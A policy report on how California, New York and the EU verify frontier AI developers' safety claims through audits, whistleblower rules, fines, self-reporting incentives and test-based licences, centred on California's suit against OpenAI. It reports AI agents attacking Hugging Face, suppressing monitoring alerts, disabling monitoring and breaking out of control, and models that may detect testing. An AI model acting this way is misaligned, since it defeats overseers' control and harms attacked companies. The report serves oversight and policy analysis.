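California's two auditing laws of September 2026 prepare for a law that would require audits, but don't require any themselves. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a version of the bill in which auditors may have no financial interest in a company beyond the audit fee, may not take a job there within 12 months of the audit, and must keep their records for ten years. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through a state website.

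In that version, the auditor gives the report to the company it audited. The auditor may disclose confidential details in response to an official inquiry, but a regulator would first have to know there was something to ask about.

SB 813 would create a commission to write the standards that auditors apply. As the bill stood in June, the commission would have seven members, including two from businesses that develop or use AI, and would start work by July 2027. The commission would write a minimum standard for complying with state law and a more demanding one for safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The state would designate its most expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", which could judge models against the higher standard.

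Under the 2026 version of SB 813, a developer would not become liable merely by failing a standard. The 2025 version was more favourable to the industry. It would have given developers certified by a private body a legal presumption against liability for harm, and so a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. The committee's summary of the 2026 version does not list this protection.

Industry groups opposed both bills. The Business Software Alliance argued that AI auditing lacks agreed standards, rules of professional conduct and enough resources. That was a fair description in 2025, and the two laws are partly an attempt to supply the standards and rules of conduct. But under both laws the company still pays its auditor, which was one of the conditions that made Gujarat's pollution audits unreliable. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are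 "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, CalMatters reports.

### Employees who know the report is misleading

An employee can reveal facts that an auditor would need months to find. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting these risks. A covered employee can sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

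The main criticism of SB 53 is that its whistleblower protections cover too few people. They apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Contractors, people who recently resigned, and engineers who happen to find a falsified test result may not be covered.

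Suppose ten people know that a report is misleading. Each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities if the law protects them and a 1% chance if it doesn't, independently of the others. If the law protects all ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one will speak up. If it protects only three, the chance falls to 20%.

Industry groups that opposed the whistleblower rules in AB 1405 argued that California's general employment law already protects people who report wrongdoing. They are partly right. That law should cover an engineer who reports a false statement that SB 53 forbids, but it may not cover one who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. The state's November recommendations would extend SB 53's protection to contractors and former employees, but not to current engineers who have no safety role.

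### What a misleading report costs

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a materially false statement, fails to publish a required document or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), only the Attorney General can bring the case. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

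The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or, if its annual worldwide turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 3% of that turnover. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe and about $1 million under SB 53.

The table applies the earlier formula to that developer, assuming that a false report would gain the company $100 million, which it would lose if the regulator found out.

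| Law | Maximum fine | Detection rate needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Above 99% |
| California SB 53, the same falsehood in four quarterly summaries, if each counts separately | $4 million | Above 96% |
| New York RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | Above 97% |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | Above 14.3% |

Regulators rarely impose these maximums. If the Commission charged a tenth of its limit, or $60 million, it would need to detect more than 62.5% of false reports, which is still far more achievable than 99%.

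Developers also risk more by being careless in Europe than in California. The Commission can fine a company for negligently supplying wrong information, whereas California's SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that ran hurried tests and honestly reported low scores might have a defence in California but not in Europe. The European rule gives companies a reason to test properly before making reassuring claims, though it may also encourage them to fill their reports with warnings.

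Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws. It accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly through misleading statements about the safety of its testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The court might instead count misleading statements, or the people who saw them, and reach a much larger sum.

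The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the conduct. That is a serious threat, but on its own it would only leave a company where it would have been if it had been honest. A developer that expected to escape detection even occasionally would still profit from dishonesty on average. A court order could matter more than either payment. Ho thinks a judge could require OpenAI to monitor its agents better.

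### What the truth costs

The complaint against OpenAI relies heavily on the company's own disclosures. Besides the 80 losses of control, Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a research report published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

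If a regulator uses a developer's published research as evidence against it, lawyers at other developers might advise their companies to publish less. The state can hardly ignore evidence just because a company volunteered it, since any company could then avoid punishment by confessing. But a regulator that punishes every admission in full will receive fewer admissions.

Suppose a developer has broken a rule that carries a $600 million fine, and the regulator has a 10% chance of finding out. Confessing and paying the full fine would cost the developer $600 million, while staying silent would cost it $60 million on average, so it probably won't report the violation.

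In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), the Harvard legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out how large a discount is needed. The regulator should charge those who report themselves the average penalty for staying silent, or slightly less. In the example, a charge just under $60 million would make developers prefer to confess.

The discount for self-reporting doesn't encourage more violations, because the expected cost of breaking the rule stays about the same. The regulator also saves the cost of investigating companies that come forward. Companies that dislike risk benefit too, because they pay a certain, smaller sum instead of risking a huge one. If developers committed 20 such violations a year, the regulator would hear about all 20 instead of two, and could warn other companies in time to fix the problem.

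The reduction in penalty for self-reporting has to be large enough to encourage reports, but not so large that a developer could profit by breaking a rule and then reporting itself. The aviation programme for reporting pilots' mistakes avoids this problem by excluding deliberate violations. A regulator could similarly limit leniency to developers that report a violation before anyone else finds it, and make them give up what they gained from it.

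Penalties from other sources can also defeat the scheme. Suppose the violation would lead to $100 million in private lawsuits once it became known. Silence would now cost $70 million on average, from a 10% chance of paying $700 million. Confession would cost $100 million even if the regulator imposed no fine, so no discount could make it worthwhile.

California cannot promise OpenAI leniency on behalf of other states or the federal government. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI keep its records of the Hugging Face breach, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and Florida's Attorney General has asked for an order to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

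Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act's article on fines for general-purpose models specifies a lower fine for developers that report themselves. SB 53 does make candour less risky by keeping incident reports and internal-use summaries confidential. The Legislature could go further, at little expense, by offering a short amnesty for late reports. A company that discovers it missed the 15-day deadline for an incident report now risks a fine by filing late, which gives it one reason to stay silent.

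Stronger powers to act on bad news give developers more reason to hide it. If the state could shut down a dangerous model, a developer might save $1 billion by hiding the danger, instead of the $100 million in the earlier example. To deter this with a $600 million fine, the regulator would need to detect more than 62.5% of false reports, up from 14.3%. A legislature that creates a shutdown power therefore needs to improve detection at the same time.

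The state still needs the power to act, since officials who can do nothing about a danger gain little from hearing of it. But limits on that power can reduce a company's incentive to hide dangers. UA.News reports that under California's November proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed, and developers could challenge the order in court. A company that expected a week's pause would have less reason to hide a danger than one that expected to lose its product.

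### Licences that depend on test results

A regulator might avoid relying on confessions or fines by making the market unprofitable for developers whose models fail its requirements. Singh and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind, which works as follows:

1. The regulator sets a requirement that it can test from outside, such as refusing more than 90% of dangerous requests.
2. A developer that wants to sell its model pays an entry fee.
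3. The developer picks a licence from a menu. Each licence specifies how much the developer may charge, depending on how the model does in the test.
4. The regulator runs the test, and the results determine the ceiling on the developer's income.

The regulator designs the menu of licences so that a developer whose model fails the requirement cannot expect to recover its fee on any of them, while a developer whose model meets the requirement can expect to profit from at least one.

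Suppose the fee is $15 million, and the ceiling on income starts at the same amount and can never exceed $250 million. Under one possible licence, the ceiling rises by 5% each time the model refuses a dangerous request and falls by 45% each time it complies. The gains and losses cancel out on average for a model that refuses exactly 90% of requests. After 100 requests, a model that refused 95 would have a ceiling of about $78 million, while one that refused 85 would have a ceiling of about $120,000.

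A developer that knows its model refuses 85% of requests would therefore stay out of the market, and the regulator would learn from that decision what a report might have hidden. Singh and colleagues tested the idea on two classifiers that identified birds in pictures, using a fee of 15 units and a cap of 250. The classifier that relied too much on the picture's background never recovered its fee, while the one trained to avoid this reached the cap.

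The scheme assumes that developers know how their models will perform and care only about expected profit. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce the ceilings and that test results fairly represent how the model behaves in use. The last assumption is doubtful for models that can tell when they are being tested. The requirement must also meet the earlier condition that mixing failing results can't produce a pass.

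Even if those assumptions held, the scheme would work better for refusal rates than for catastrophic risk, which no test can measure by averaging over a few hundred cases. It also would not affect a developer that used a dangerous model internally without trying to sell it. A regulator could still borrow the central idea, which is to make companies stake money on claims the regulator can test.

### Disclosure first, or outside tests now

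Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects both to SB 53's lack of verification and to how little the law requires developers to do about catastrophic risks. A company could publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing on those risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new version. Even a developer that found a serious catastrophic risk in a model already on the market would have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. ARI wants agencies with the power to set standards and respond to emergencies.

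The Carnegie researchers defend SB 53 as a first stage. They write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter" and that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still think disclosure is worth having early, because it produces the evidence for later rules.

The two sides disagree less than it first appears. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step for California and mainly objects to copying the law at the federal level. Congress might take many years to amend a weak law, while California's Legislature can do so within a year or so. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted in February that compulsory audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

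The remaining disagreement is over how soon to add compulsory tests. California's November recommendations favour adding them now. Licensed verification organizations would test models against the state's standards and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke an auditor's licence, and officials might assign auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Governor Newsom vetoed compulsory audits and a shutdown requirement in 2024, but in September he asked agencies how to introduce both, CalMatters reports.

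Part of the industry now supports stricter regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in June that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation" and proposed that the government block the release of models that fail safety tests. Trade associations, however, still oppose even the optional standards in SB 813.

California could require audits of the facts in developers' safety reports now and wait to set safety standards until the tests improve. There is no agreed test for whether a model would escape its developer's control, so a state standard written in 2027 could soon be useless. But an auditor can already count how many code changes an expert reviewed, or check whether a company ran the tests it listed.

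The OpenAI case gives each side some support. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, yet California still had to rely on a subpoena and older laws to investigate. Developers often disclosed other breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. But once California used its legal powers to investigate, OpenAI's voluntary disclosures supplied much of the evidence in the state's complaint.

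The White House prefers a voluntary approach. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord also provides for external auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Its advantages are that it covers companies across the country and needed no vote in Congress.

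A regulator can learn very little from the signatures themselves, because all six companies signed the same text on the same day, whatever their internal controls were like. The audits could be more informative if each company published its auditor's name, the questions it let the auditor examine and the full conclusions, and a company that refused would then stand out.

### Laws, proposals and enforcement by December 2026

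| Measure | Status | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | No fine publicly known |
| SB 53 penalties and whistleblower rules | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | No penalty publicly known |
| New York RAISE Act penalties | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 | Not yet possible |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law. Ban on false statements from 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Not yet possible |
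| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Law, with state agencies under orders to speed up the work | No duty on developers to commission an audit |
| California's November recommendations | Proposal | None |
| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | No legal enforcement possible |
| Licences based on test results | Academic proposal | Small experiments only |

A European fine before December would have been very fast, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond.

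The most important enforcement action so far is California's case against OpenAI, the first by any state over the cyberattacks. Press accounts of the complaint describe no separate claim under SB 53. But California's unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its case. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI argues that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

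From 7 December, California legislators can introduce bills based on the November recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign or veto them.
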